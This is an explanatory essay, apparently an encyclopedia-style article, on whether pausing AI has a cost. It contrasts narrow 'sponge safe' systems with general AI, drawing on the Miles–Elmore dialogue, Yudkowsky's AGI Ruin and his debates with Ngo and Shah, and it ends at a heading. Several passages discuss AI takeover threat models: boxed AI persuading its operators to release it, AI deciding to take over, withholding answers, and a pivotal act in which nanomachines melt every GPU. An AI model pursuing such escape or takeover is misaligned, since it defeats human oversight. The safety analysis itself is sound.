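# The cost of slowing AI: delayed benefits from narrow systems and the "sponge safe" argument

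## What is the argument that slowing AI has a cost?

Researchers and campaigners have called for a moratorium, or pause, on artificial intelligence (AI). This would be a binding or voluntary halt to some class of AI work, either for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition. Most of them fear that humans would lose control of systems more capable than people. But AI also helps radiologists read mammograms and biologists predict the structures of proteins, and a halt broad enough to cover the dangerous systems could also cover programs like these. The cost of delay is the lives, health and wealth that people would lose because such benefits came later.

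In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, published on the online forum LessWrong in October 2023, Miles argues that stopping all AI development and deployment would delay "sponge safe" narrow systems that could save or improve a great many lives. "There's a real cost to slowing things down," he says. The term "sponge safe" comes from a remark attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that a sponge is passively safe because it is too weak to do serious damage even if nobody guards it. Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, was discussing the slogan "Pause AI" with Elmore, who organises protests for a pause. Elmore liked the slogan because it is broad and hard to misread as a call for anything dangerous, but Miles thought people could misread it as a demand to stop all development and deployment.

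Elmore disagreed that this would be a misreading, answering, "I do mean pause development and deployment, I think." She thinks critics currently have to prove that AI is dangerous, and she wants developers to have to prove that it is safe before they continue. She was not sure that anyone could safely find out whether very capable AI is safe. She was willing to acknowledge AI's benefits, but only in settings where doing so would not make the warning less clear.

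A reader commenting under the dialogue quoted Miles's sentence and did not dispute that slowing AI has a cost, but called that cost trivial next to the ruin that general AI could bring. The reader compared it to giving up a family visit because the plane might well crash.

Later in the conversation, Miles said he was convinced that pausing is better than not pausing, but he had doubts about campaigning for it because he thought any given policy had at least a 20 per cent chance of making things worse. He also thinks that most AI has been good so far and will stay good for a while, and that society's usual way of handling new technology suits it. For example, a company releases a biased system, people discover the bias and complain, governments act, and the company fixes it. He argued that if every company first had to show that its system had no problems at all, many problems that the systems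 could solve would go unsolved for longer, and that this would do more harm than the systems' faults.

### Why some people want a pause

That cycle of release and repair depends on somebody being able to make the repair, and the case for a pause starts from the possibility that nobody may be able to. In Miles's account, ordinary technology turns out mostly good because it gets people more of what they want, and most people want mostly good things. A sufficiently general AI might get more of what it wants, which could be almost anything. It might also automate research and produce fifty years of invention in one, leaving people little time to notice a mistake. *The Problem*, by research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied these risks for many years, argues that smarter-than-human AI built this decade would lead to an unprecedented catastrophe.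 It cites the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which many senior researchers endorsed and which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Supporters of a pause want time to learn how to build such systems safely, or to find out that nobody can.

### What a pause would hold back

Miles and Elmore were arguing about two pairs of terms. One pair is development, which means building and training a system, and deployment, which means putting it to use. If only development halts, a hospital can keep using the scan-reading program it already has, or buy another that is already finished and on sale. If only deployment halts, the laboratory can keep working, but the hospital can't get the finished program. Elmore wants to halt both, which makes sense if the danger is loss of control, because a sufficiently capable system might do harm before anyone released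 it. That reasoning is much weaker for a program that only reads mammograms.

Narrow AI is built for one task or one field. General AI handles many kinds of task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does so at about human level, and superintelligence does so far above it. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025), Aguirre bases his whole proposal on this division. He wants humanity to block the development of AGI and superintelligence and build other things instead. So at least one prominent supporter of a halt does not object to narrow systems like the mammogram program.

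The word "AI" covers far more than either of these groups usually has in mind. A commenter on *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Google's search engine and the statistics package SPSS would both have counted as advanced narrow AI by 1970s standards. Nobody campaigns to switch off SPSS, but a literal reading of "pause all AI" gives no clear way to decide which systems to exclude.

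"Slowing down" can also mean several things. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay that urged people worried about extinction to take the option seriously, Grace (2022) includes a general loss of speed, as when funding for the whole field falls. She also includes a shift of people and money from riskier projects to other work, and a halt to particular categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. These would affect the development of a narrow medical system very differently. A general fall in funding would probably slow it. A shift of effort away from very large models might speed it up if some of the engineers moved to medicine, and a halt by category would affect it only if the category were poorly defined.

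### How to count a delay

One of Grace's examples shows how to count the cost of a delay, though she uses it to show how weakly economic forces can pull people towards a valuable invention. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939. In 1930, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans. To measure the harm of the delay, one would count only the deaths penicillin would have prevented between the date when it could have reached patients and the date when it did. That loss is smaller than the whole death toll for the period, and much smaller than the whole value of penicillin, because the drug did eventually arrive. Most people went without it for some years, but patients who died in that time of infections it would have cured never benefited from it.

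The losses from a delay fall mainly on people who are alive at the time. Grace reports a personal form of this worry among people who expect advanced AI to bring very long and thriving lives. A short delay would hardly matter to posterity, but they fear their own generation could die just before advanced AI arrives. Grace lists this among the less altruistic reasons for not wanting to slow down. It concerns the benefits of very advanced AI, whereas Miles's remark was about narrow systems that are harmless and nearly ready.

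### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some AI systems are useful and harmless.
2. A broad moratorium would delay them.
3. When a useful system is delayed, people lose lives or welfare that it would have saved or provided.
4. So a broad moratorium has a cost, and its benefits must exceed that cost if it is to be worth having.

"Harmless" in the first premise must mean incapable of catastrophe. Miles's example of an ordinary AI problem is a biased system, which harms people, but in a way that others can discover and correct. If "harmless" meant free of every fault, the argument would apply to very few programs.

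Whether a moratorium would delay narrow systems depends on how governments or companies carry it out. In a discussion of *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant says that most advocates of a pause, as he or she understands them, want to limit the supply of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which companies train large models. Training an advanced robot also takes a great deal of computing, so the limit would slow robotics as well as chatbots. A moratorium can therefore delay a narrow system that its rules don't cover, by making the hardware scarce. The size of the delay would depend on how much computing the system needs, and some systems need little.

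Delays in medicine clearly lead to deaths. The dialogue gives the example of vaccines, where inventing one a year sooner can save thousands of people, yet most of the public feels no urgency about that either. In a harsher example from Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban caused at most that many deaths a year, and probably far fewer, since trials might have failed and no vaccine reaches everybody. Grace lists strep A vaccines alongside nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning, all of which societies have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, to show that such restraint is common. If she is right, the harm from delay cannot by itself show that a pause on AI is outlandish, because people have accepted such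 harm many times, sometimes for poor reasons.

The last step assumes that one should decide by weighing the losses from a pause against the gains. Elmore resists this a little. How much risk to accept for how much benefit seems subjective to her, and she thinks campaigners can avoid the question because most people, when asked, are cautious about dangers on this scale. She drew on opinion polls of Americans, though the people affected are everyone on Earth. Her reply may work as a guide to campaigning, but it is weaker as an answer to the argument, since a cautious person still weighs risk against benefit and simply gives the risk more weight. Elmore weighs them herself elsewhere in the dialogue, where she calls the loss of some decades before AGI "clearly a worthwhile trade".

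The argument establishes that slowing AI has a cost, but not how large that cost is. A person could accept every step and still support the broadest pause anyone has proposed, as the reader who called the cost trivial seems to do.

### Opposing a pause or narrowing one

The losses from slowing AI are an argument against a pause only if they are larger than whatever the pause would gain. Opponents of a pause made this kind of case in the first weeks of the public debate. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. *Stop the AI Pause* appeared the following week from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Adam Thierer of R Street, Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution wrote the article.

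The three had just served on an AI commission that the US Chamber of Commerce had assembled, and they drew on its witnesses' testimony. At the Cleveland Clinic they had heard about AI that detects strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and about new treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. A pause, they wrote, might mean "delaying and foregoing these advances". They expected AI to make nuclear fission reactors more efficient, help control fusion reactors, and improve carbon capture and forecasts of climate effects. They thought existing law on civil rights, consumer protection and defective products could deal with most of the harms, and that a halt in the democracies would give China an advantage.

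Their list illustrates the first premise, but it contains no estimate of the losses from a six-month halt. "Delaying" benefits is also a much smaller loss than "foregoing" them, and a six-month halt mainly threatens delay. They observe that many of these advances will take years to develop and adopt in any case, which they meant as reassurance that regulators would have time to act. The same observation implies that a short pause in training new models need not hold up a stroke detector already in clinical testing.

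The article also misdescribes the letter as a call to freeze "deployment and research" on AI technologies. The signatories had asked for a halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest general model. Six months later, Miles worried about a very similar misreading, and in this case professional policy analysts had made it.

Someone who wants a pause can answer the same argument by limiting the pause to dangerous systems. The second premise then fails, and most of the cost is avoided. Yama, another reader of the dialogue, thought Miles was asking for this. In the aeroplane comparison, narrow AI is like texting your parents instead of flying to see them. A text is a poorer substitute for the visit, but it puts nobody at risk, and Yama did not want the campaign against the flight to stop people texting by accident. Yama still wanted people to stay off the plane,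 and asked only that campaigners be very specific about what they were trying to prevent.

The reader who had called the cost trivial was not persuaded, because companies will push against any policy that restrains them and could use an exemption to present a large, broadly capable system as technically narrow. If a single success of that kind could be catastrophic, it may be better to accept a blunt rule that also blocks some harmless systems. Yama's proposal therefore depends on whether somebody can write a definition of narrow AI that a determined company could not get around. A third participant doubted that campaigners could steer governments so precisely. This person wrote that there are many more ways to cripple progress than to speed it up, so a push in roughly the right direction might be enough, "with a lot of collateral damage".

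## What does it mean to say that a sponge is safe?

A pause that exempts harmless systems needs a definition of "harmless", and the sponge comparison provides one. A sponge can't do much harm, so nobody has to guard it or stand ready to switch it off. It also isn't very useful. Yudkowsky brought up the sponge to make this last point, and Miles later used it to make nearly the opposite one.

### Where the remark comes from

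The sponge remark comes from the fifth item in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), a long list of reasons for expecting the first really powerful AI to kill everyone. In that item, he argues that building only a very weak system doesn't solve the problem, because more developers will become able to build a stronger one, and eventually one of them will. When someone proposes using AI only for a job that seems safe, he usually replies either that the job turns out to need very powerful thinking, or that doing only that job won't stop another laboratory from destroying the world a few months later. He writes that a sponge is passively safe, in that it does nothing dangerous, but building one doesn't prevent Facebook's AI researchers from catching up with the leading developer and destroying the world.

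Yudkowsky had made the argument before, without the sponge, in *Safe but useless*, a short wiki entry he last edited in June 2016. It discusses a common complaint about AI safety proposals, that a measure strict enough to make an AI safe would also make it useless. He compares such an AI to a pair of safety scissors. If the scissors are just sharp enough to cut paper, someone who tries hard enough can still get hurt. If the maker wraps the blades in foam rubber, nobody gets hurt, but the scissors no longer cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that is a defence only if someone can name a very useful thing to do by cutting clay. He recommends a rock as the ideal safe but useless agent for anyone who wants to study the problem mathematically.

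Miles used the phrase "sponge safe" in the dialogue that LessWrong user jacobjacob moderated. He put it in quotation marks and did not define it, and Elmore replied without asking what he meant, so both probably knew the phrase. But Miles expected his narrow systems to save lives, which nobody would expect of Yudkowsky's rock.

### Safety that needs no upkeep

A sponge is passively safe only because it is weak. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky contrasts this with a nuclear reactor's core, which can run safely for years, but only while its operators maintain the design properties that keep it from going supercritical and melting down. He thinks an AGI strong enough to protect the world would be like the core, because it would be able to kill everybody and would be safe only if its builders had successfully designed it not to.

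A sponge is safe because it is too weak to do harm, so if its owners forget about it for ten years, it only gets dirty. A reactor's safety depends on its operators, and it may be destroyed if they forget about it for an afternoon. Either can have a clean safety record, so the record alone doesn't show whether a thing has done no harm because it is weak or because people have looked after it well. If the staff leave or a thief takes the machine, only weakness still protects anyone.

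A passively safe program can still do lesser harm, as Miles's biased system does. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), a paper about AI systems that only answer questions, gives news aggregators as an existing example of weak manipulation, because they feed users stories that reinforce their views.

Software differs from a sponge because people can change what it is able to do. *Safety Cases* (2024), which sets out ways for developers to justify the safety of advanced AI, addresses this in its discussion of inability arguments, in which a developer claims that a system is incapable of causing an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. A "red team", a group that plays the part of an attacker, first works out how the system or its users could cause such an outcome if nothing restrained them. The team then designs proxy tasks that any system capable of carrying out those attacks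 could also do. Finally, the developer trains the system further on the proxy tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and checks whether it still fails.

Failing the tasks shows that a system is sponge safe only if the extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has, and the red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the AI are. The system must also remain incapable while it learns or while people modify it. A developer could argue that improvements in scaffolding, the software that people build around a model to help it do more, will be too small to matter, or could promise to monitor progress and reassess. But monitoring is a form of upkeep, which a sponge doesn't need. A large general model that fails every proxy task today is therefore less like a sponge than a small mammogram reader that would be hard to turn into anything else,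 whatever tests regulators eventually use to sort real systems.

### Why safety by itself is easy

Yudkowsky starts from the fact that anyone can make a system safe by giving up its purpose. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, likewise acknowledged in 2025 that safety is easy if it is the only goal. In the wiki entry's extreme example, a superintelligence is locked in a box and can only answer whether a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory. A single yes or no leaves the box, at one particular time, so the machine may have no way to persuade its operators to let it out. It could fail to report a theorem it was able to prove, but if a separate proof-checker reported that the theorem was provable, people could very likely trust the answer. But Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to save the world by sometimes learning for certain that a theorem is provable.

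A boxed AI is not passively safe, because it may be enormously powerful and everyone depends on the box to contain it. It resembles a sponge only in how little it can do for its owners, who chose that limit deliberately.

Yudkowsky also holds that the power to do great good is usually the power to do great harm, just as scissors that cut paper will cut skin. He applied this to AI in September 2021, in the first of a series of long online conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who was more hopeful than he was about how things would go. Yudkowsky said that nobody can train a system to be very good at driving red cars without coming close to one that drives blue cars. Its builders can try to make it refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't keep it from having the ability, because both jobs use the same skills. He thinks many useful and dangerous jobs are related in this way,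 and that people overlook this when they ask for an AI that does one and not the other.

The word "usually" is needed because some things do a lot of good without being able to do as much harm. Miles mentions one in the dialogue when he argues that technology often changes more than campaigning does. He thinks the invention of effective, reliable birth control had a bigger impact than advocacy for women's rights. A contraceptive pill has no comparable power to destroy. It did so much good because it gave a great many people something they wanted, and nobody had to overpower anyone to provide it. A mammogram reader helps in the same way, one patient at a time. The capacity for good is much more closely tied to the capacity for harm in jobs that capable people would resist, because a system that can do such a job must be able to defeat them.

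Calling an AI "safe" describes an achievement only if we also say how useful the AI is. A carmaker could truthfully claim that its car never crashes if the car had no engine. A buyer would need to know how far and how fast the car goes to judge whether the claim is impressive. Likewise, it may be very hard to build an AI that designs new machines safely, even though it is easy to build one that sorts photographs safely.

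### The pivotal weak act

Yudkowsky sets the required level of usefulness extremely high, and he explained why to Ngo by describing what he considered a best case. For three months to two years, only a few groups might have AGI that can be scaled to dangerously superhuman levels, and they might all decide not to scale it far enough to destroy the world. But the technology would spread, and eventually somebody reckless would have it. So during that period someone must do something that stops the world from ending when everyone else catches up. Yudkowsky calls this a pivotal act.

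Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act needs superhuman AI, because he knows of none that people could carry out today without it. His usual example is to build tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU on Earth. He chose this example to show how much power a pivotal act needs, and told Ngo that he doesn't plan to do it. He said he had a different act in mind, which would be easier to do safely but politically unacceptable.

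A pivotal weak act would avoid the problem. *AGI Ruin* defines this as something an AI could do while weak enough to be passively safe, but that would still prevent every other AGI from destroying the world. It says nobody has named such an act because none exists. Stopping all other developers takes a great deal of power, because they don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as whoever tries to stop them. A system with that much power is too strong for weakness to keep it safe.

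This is quite persuasive as an argument about pivotal acts, because a pivotal act by definition has to work against resistance. But the argument assumes that governments will not themselves stop the other developers. Yudkowsky says as much near the start of the list, where he sees no way for everyone to retreat to safe, weak problems. A moratorium that held would make them retreat. The world would then need a pivotal act much less, and weak AI would no longer have to be judged by whether it could carry one out.

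### Two uses of the sponge

Yudkowsky uses the sponge to show that safety alone proves little, whereas Miles uses it to pick out systems that nobody has a reason to delay. Both can be right because they are judging systems by different jobs. A program that reads mammograms can't stop another company's dangerous AI from killing people, so in that respect it is no more useful than a sponge. But it can still find a tumour early enough for a surgeon to remove it, and the best reason for letting hospitals use it now is that it is too weak to be dangerous.

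Whether a system is useful also depends on the job it is meant to do. Yudkowsky calls the theorem machine useless because it can't save the world, but many mathematicians would be glad to have it.

Distinguishing the two uses reveals a bad argument on each side of the debate about a pause. Someone who defends AI in general by pointing to mammogram readers has shown that weak systems can be safe, which Yudkowsky never denied. This isn't evidence that powerful systems are safe, since the mammogram reader is safe because it is weak. Someone who wants to pause everything may object that narrow AI won't protect anyone from AGI. That is a reason not to rely on narrow AI for protection, but they need a separate argument for pausing it, such as the worry among the dialogue's readers that companies would abuse any exemption.

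People can easily slide from one use to the other without noticing. In November 2021, when Shah and Yudkowsky discussed the earlier conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky described how he thinks optimists do it. When asked how powerful their AI would be, they briefly picture it handing over complete recipes for protein factories that go on to build nanotechnology, and answer that it would be very powerful. When asked how safe it would be, they picture it giving a mathematician a hint about a proof, and answer that it would be very safe. Their description of the AI is so vague that they never notice they have pictured two different machines. Yudkowsky recommends being concrete, and gives the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who heard a class discussing "essential objects", asked whether a brick was one, and found that everyone in the room had a different idea of what the term meant.

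The same test is useful for estimating the benefits that a pause would delay. The system cited as safe must be the one that would provide those benefits. A campaigner against a pause can fairly cite the harmlessness of an AI that reads mammograms when counting the tumours it would find, but not when counting a cure for every cancer, unless there is some reason to think that such a weak system could find the cure.

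### Is there anything between the sponge and the dangerous AI?

Ngo thought there could be many useful systems between a sponge and a world-destroying superintelligence. He told Yudkowsky that a system trained mainly to make predictions would probably lack much of the mental machinery that people use to pursue their goals. So an AI might understand the world much better than people do while being much less inclined to act on it. He asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Ngo imagined training it with one program that sets theorems and another that proves them. He expected it could become far better than any human at proofs without caring about anything outside mathematics. He took GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence for this, since it could do a number of reasoning tasks and didn't seem to be trying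 to achieve much.

Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He imagined that aliens had promised to hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers that he thought was only slightly beyond human reach. In that case, he said, humanity might be able to save the world by building a shallow mind that memorised huge numbers of simple patterns in proofs and searched through them very deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out.

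Yudkowsky did not accept that such a machine would help much with the real problem. Ngo had hoped that AI could work out how to make AI safe before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that this work has little in common with proving one theorem without thinking too deeply, because it would require an AI to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considered both of these more dangerous than designing nanomachines. He also thought Ngo was underestimating how much mathematics has in common with everything else. People prove theorems with abilities they also use to make stone tools and deal with one another, and an AI that got good enough at mathematics might acquire those abilities too.

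Ngo asked how far above human level a system trained only to answer questions and understand the world could get before it decided to take over. Yudkowsky said the difference between a village idiot and Einstein, which he normally regards as tiny, might matter. He thought an AGI at the village idiot's level, trained only on fields like mathematics, could give people some useful answers and would probably not destroy the world, provided Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. He was more worried about the Einstein level. Ngo replied that evolution had done very little to optimise human brains for science, so an AI as good as Einstein at science should be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true in a broad sense, but he thought anyone who didn't know what the two abilities have in common would keep overestimating how good they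 could make an AI at science without also making it good at taking over the world.

That concession helps Miles's argument a good deal. Even a dim general intelligence that does mathematics is much more capable than a program that reads mammograms, and Yudkowsky, who is about as pessimistic as anyone in this debate, thought it would probably be safe. He and Ngo disagreed about more capable AI that does original science. A person can agree with Yudkowsky about those systems and still want the hospital to have its mammogram program.

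### Nonwet water

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drafted a summary of the argument for his newsletter and sent it to Ngo and Yudkowsky to check. Shah described Ngo as hoping for narrow systems that would save the world by doing better research on AI safety. Yudkowsky objected that the work itself would make such AI dangerous, however narrowly the AI went about it. He wrote that asking for safely weak systems that do "world-savingly strong tasks" is almost always asking for "nonwet water".

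Ngo had also suggested a general AI that only writes plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this would hardly help, because a plan powerful enough to save the world that nobody fully understood could kill everyone even if people carried it out. An AI whose plans were too weak to lead to anything superhuman would be harmless, he said, but only because its makers had made it "strategically isomorphic to a rock", meaning that it would make no more difference to who survives than a rock would.

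Most useful plans, like a rock, have no effect on humanity's chances of survival. For example, an AI that worked out a better timetable for a hospital's operating theatres might let surgeons treat more patients every week. Yudkowsky's reply refutes the idea that a harmless planner could save the world, but it gives no reason to forbid an AI from planning the timetable.

Ngo also corrected the summary, and one of his corrections challenges the idea that narrow systems are as safe as sponges. Shah had written that narrow AI might be able to save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out the good plans and refuse the bad ones. Ngo did not endorse this, because he thought plenty of people would be willing to use narrow AI for things that could destroy the world. A program that only designed new viruses would be as narrow as a mammogram reader, but nobody should call it sponge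 safe, since a system can do a single job and still be very dangerous. Ngo also disliked the word "narrow" because he meant to include every system that lacks the intelligence and agency to destroy the world, and some of those would be general. He pointed out that humans are general intelligences, and he did not think every AGI would be able to destroy the world either.

Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that powerful planning towards real-world goals is frightening, and that people will end up building systems that do it. He was more hopeful because he thought there was a fair chance that developers would give such systems good enough goals without much special effort, and he expected some agreement among them not to do the riskiest things. He also thought that many partial measures would raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes lethal, even if none solved the problem. For example, a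 planner that relies on people to carry out its plans can cause extinction only if the plans are too complicated for those people to realise where they lead. Such measures might keep humanity safe until AI was strong enough for a pivotal act.

Shah traced much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to how they expected AI to improve. In his account, current systems work by long lists of shallow rules of thumb. Shah expected the rules to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to real planning, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right, there should be a wide range of systems that are useful and not yet lethal, and developers should get some warning as they approach its upper end. If the change is sharp, the range might still be wide, but a laboratory could pass the upper end without knowing. In both cases, a mammogram reader is near the bottom of the range.

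### Attempts to build something in the middle

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes making a powerful AI safe, without making it as inert as a rock, by limiting how much it changes the world. Programmers would tell the AI to make some paperclips or kill some cancer cells and otherwise disturb as little as possible, so they would not have to spell out everything that people value. Impact is hard to define, though, because any action, and even inaction, has effects that spread indefinitely into the future. One suggestion in the paper is to describe the world with a huge number of well-chosen variables and count an action as low-impact if it barely changes any of them.

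They then have to avoid designing a sponge. An AI that had no impact at all would be useless, so they have to make sure that its impact is "not too low". They think there are ways to do this, partly because people often know the good effect they want much more clearly than the bad effects they fear. A doctor can say which tumour should shrink, but nobody could list every way a powerful machine might ruin the world. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* describes a similar trade-off with its low-bandwidth Oracle, which can only choose its answer from a limited set that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. A longer list would make the Oracle more useful, but it would also give people more chances to mistake an unsafe answer for a safe one.

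*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops an idea close to Ngo's, that an AI which only predicts need not have goals. During training, developers never reward the Predictor for what its predictions cause, so it should have no reason to distort them. Once it is in use, a separate guardrail can reject answers that seem too likely to cause harm. To bring about a particular harm, the Predictor would have to estimate the risk as below the guardrail's threshold on each set of critical questions that together make the harm possible.

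The paper then limits the chance that training produces a Predictor like that. Loss is a measure of how wrong a predictor is, so one can group all possible predictors into bands with roughly equal loss. Call the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band R, and let C be the most that the training process can multiply that share. Then:

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

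As an invented example, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training can make such predictors a hundred times more common, the probability is at most one in ten thousand. The paper gives reasons to think R is very small. If they are sound, the Predictor could be both powerful and safe, a combination Yudkowsky said would be very hard to get. But like a nuclear reactor, it would be safe only if people handled it correctly. Its developers would have to keep every reward for consequences out of its training, and a mistake about R or C could do great harm. A hospital can use a mammogram reader without an estimate of R, because even a badly trained one can do nothing worse than misread mammograms.

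## Which AI systems are safe enough that delaying them gains nothing?

People who campaign for a pause want to prevent a catastrophe, such as the death of much of humanity or a permanent loss of human control. Delaying an AI system does nothing towards that goal if the system could neither cause a catastrophe nor help anybody else cause one. A mammogram reader is an easy case, because it is hard to think of any way it could cause a catastrophe, but anyone deciding what a pause should cover would also have to apply this test to harder cases. The test is limited to catastrophe because delaying almost any product gains something, if only an extra year for its engineers to remove faults.

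### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre, who wants to block AGI but keep narrow systems, sorts AI systems by autonomy (the ability to act without a person's direction), generality (the range of tasks they can handle), and intelligence (how well they do those tasks). He thinks the worst risks come from systems strong in all three, so he suggests reading "AGI" as "autonomous general intelligence."

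He also gives a rough threshold for each property. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complicated real-world actions without much supervision, or if somebody could easily make it do so. It is strong in generality if it can do many things it wasn't specifically trained for and can learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, though a general system has to match them across a broad range of tasks. Under his scheme, a developer could train a system with one strong property without permission, but would have to register a system with two and get advance approval for one with all three.

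Counting properties is quick, but it ignores a system's area of expertise. Aguirre acknowledges this in a note, where he says an expert virology AI should probably face more scrutiny than its count alone would warrant, even if it is narrow and never acts on its own. He also warns that a tool isn't safe just because it is a tool. In his comparison, a chainsaw won't attack its owner as a pet tiger might, but it can still seriously injure someone.

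### Optimisation and influence

*Embedding safety in ML development*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that an AI can cause a catastrophe by its own efforts only if it meets three conditions. The AI must be misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what people want. It must optimise, meaning that it reliably steers some part of the world towards a small set of outcomes. It must also have influence over the world, either directly, as when it controls a robot arm, or indirectly, as when powerful people act on what it tells them. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a strong AI is aligned, so in practice a developer would have to limit its optimisation or its influence.

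The post calls a misaligned AI with great influence but no optimisation "dormant", like a deactivated nuclear bomb. It calls a misaligned AI with powerful optimisation but no influence a "sponge", and gives AlphaGo Zero as an example. AlphaGo Zero plays the board game Go far better than any person, but it is strong only at Go, so connecting it to the internet would achieve very little. Yudkowsky uses "sponge" slightly differently, for an AI that is safe because it is weak. A strong general AI with no influence, like his boxed theorem machine, is safe only as long as it stays contained.

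The post deliberately excludes harm by "bad actors" because it is about AI that goes wrong by itself. That limit is sensible in advice to engineers but not in deciding what to pause, since a terrorist with a perfectly obedient program might kill as many people as a disobedient program would. The post also doesn't specify how much influence is too much. *Which possible AI systems are relatively safe*, a question posted to an online forum, suggests a cruder check that helps with misuse. Its list of features that make a system safer includes lacking particular dangerous abilities, namely coding, building weapons, modelling people and planning. A program that designs weapons fails this check even if it has no autonomy.

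### Rating five systems

The table applies these criteria to five kinds of system. Aguirre himself rates image classifiers as weak in autonomy and driverless cars as autonomous but narrow. He rates AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, as narrow but highly intelligent. The other ratings are based on his definitions.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Influence over the world |
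|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | Weak | Weak | Strong if it matches a radiologist | Only through the doctor who reads its result |
| Protein-structure predictor | Weak | Weak | Strong | Only through the scientists who use its predictions |
| Driverless car | Strong | Weak | Strong only if it matches an expert driver | Direct, over one vehicle |
| Biological design model | Weak | Weak | Strong at its best tasks | Only through whoever makes what it designs |
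| General chatbot with tools | Strong if it can finish long tasks alone | Strong | Strong in the best current models | Direct, over whatever its tools reach |

The mammogram reader and the biological design model have almost the same ratings, but the biological design model might help somebody start an epidemic. The driverless car could not, although it is more autonomous than either. So the ratings have to be considered together with the worst that could happen if each system failed or was misused, and whether anyone has to keep working to prevent it.

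#### The mammogram reader

A mammogram reader can miss a tumour or report one that isn't there. The worst failure would probably be a hidden fault in a program that a whole country used. *Embedding safety in ML development* explains that such faults can arise when a classifier learns a feature that happened to go with the right answer in its training images. The classifier can then fail on images where that feature no longer goes with the right answer. If hospitals bought new scanners, for example, a reader might start missing tumours it used to find, and many women could die before anybody noticed. Hospitals therefore have to keep checking its accuracy to keep patients safe.

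An AI that can only read mammograms couldn't cause a catastrophe, even if it were neglected or stolen. Delaying it might make it more accurate, which is a question for medical regulators, but wouldn't make anyone safer from extinction.

The post adds that an image classifier is sponge safe only until somebody puts it into a more powerful system. A program that recognises shapes in pictures might find tumours in a hospital, pedestrians for a car or targets for an autonomous weapon. There would be reason to extend a pause on the weapon to its targeting software, but not to the hospital's program just because it works in a similar way.

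#### The protein-structure predictor

A protein-structure predictor works out a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. If it gets the shape wrong, researchers may waste months on a drug that never binds to its target, but they will usually find out in the laboratory before any patient takes the drug.

Misuse is a bigger worry with protein-structure prediction than with reading mammograms, because the shape of a protein can help people do harm as well as make medicines. But the predictor doesn't propose anything. Someone who wanted to do harm would need to know what to make, how to make it and how to use it, and the shape of one protein is a small part of that. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, makes a similar distinction. It focuses on tools that contribute materially to designing,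 engineering or optimising biological things, and gives less attention to many defensive and analytic tools, such as those for harmless classification or quality control.

A structure predictor is mostly an analytic tool, though a designer can use its predictions to decide which candidates to make. It is passively safe by itself, or very nearly so. Delaying it would gain little unless a dangerous design process lacked only the predictor, and in that case restricting the design software would make more sense.

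#### The driverless car

A driverless car can kill people, and it is the only one of the five narrow systems that acts directly on the physical world, at speed, with nobody approving each action. It stays safe only if people keep cleaning its sensors, updating its software and investigating crashes. A bad update could cause the same fault in every car of a fleet on the same day, and an attacker who got into the company's network might cause one on purpose. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of people could die before the company stopped the cars.

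That would be a terrible disaster, but not a global catastrophe. A car can hurt only people in or near it, it can't copy itself, and it soon stops if nobody refuels or charges it. These limits would hold even if the manufacturer went bankrupt and nobody maintained anything. The word "safe" therefore covers two different properties of the car: its safety on the road, which has to be maintained, and its inability to end civilisation, which is passive.

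Someone could reasonably want to delay driverless cars until they crash less often than human drivers. That decision should compare the deaths the cars cause with the deaths they prevent, and road regulators already make decisions of that kind. Aguirre would leave the cars under the considerable regulation they already face. A pause meant to prevent human extinction need not cover them, because even unsafe driverless cars don't add to that risk.

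### Narrow models that design biology

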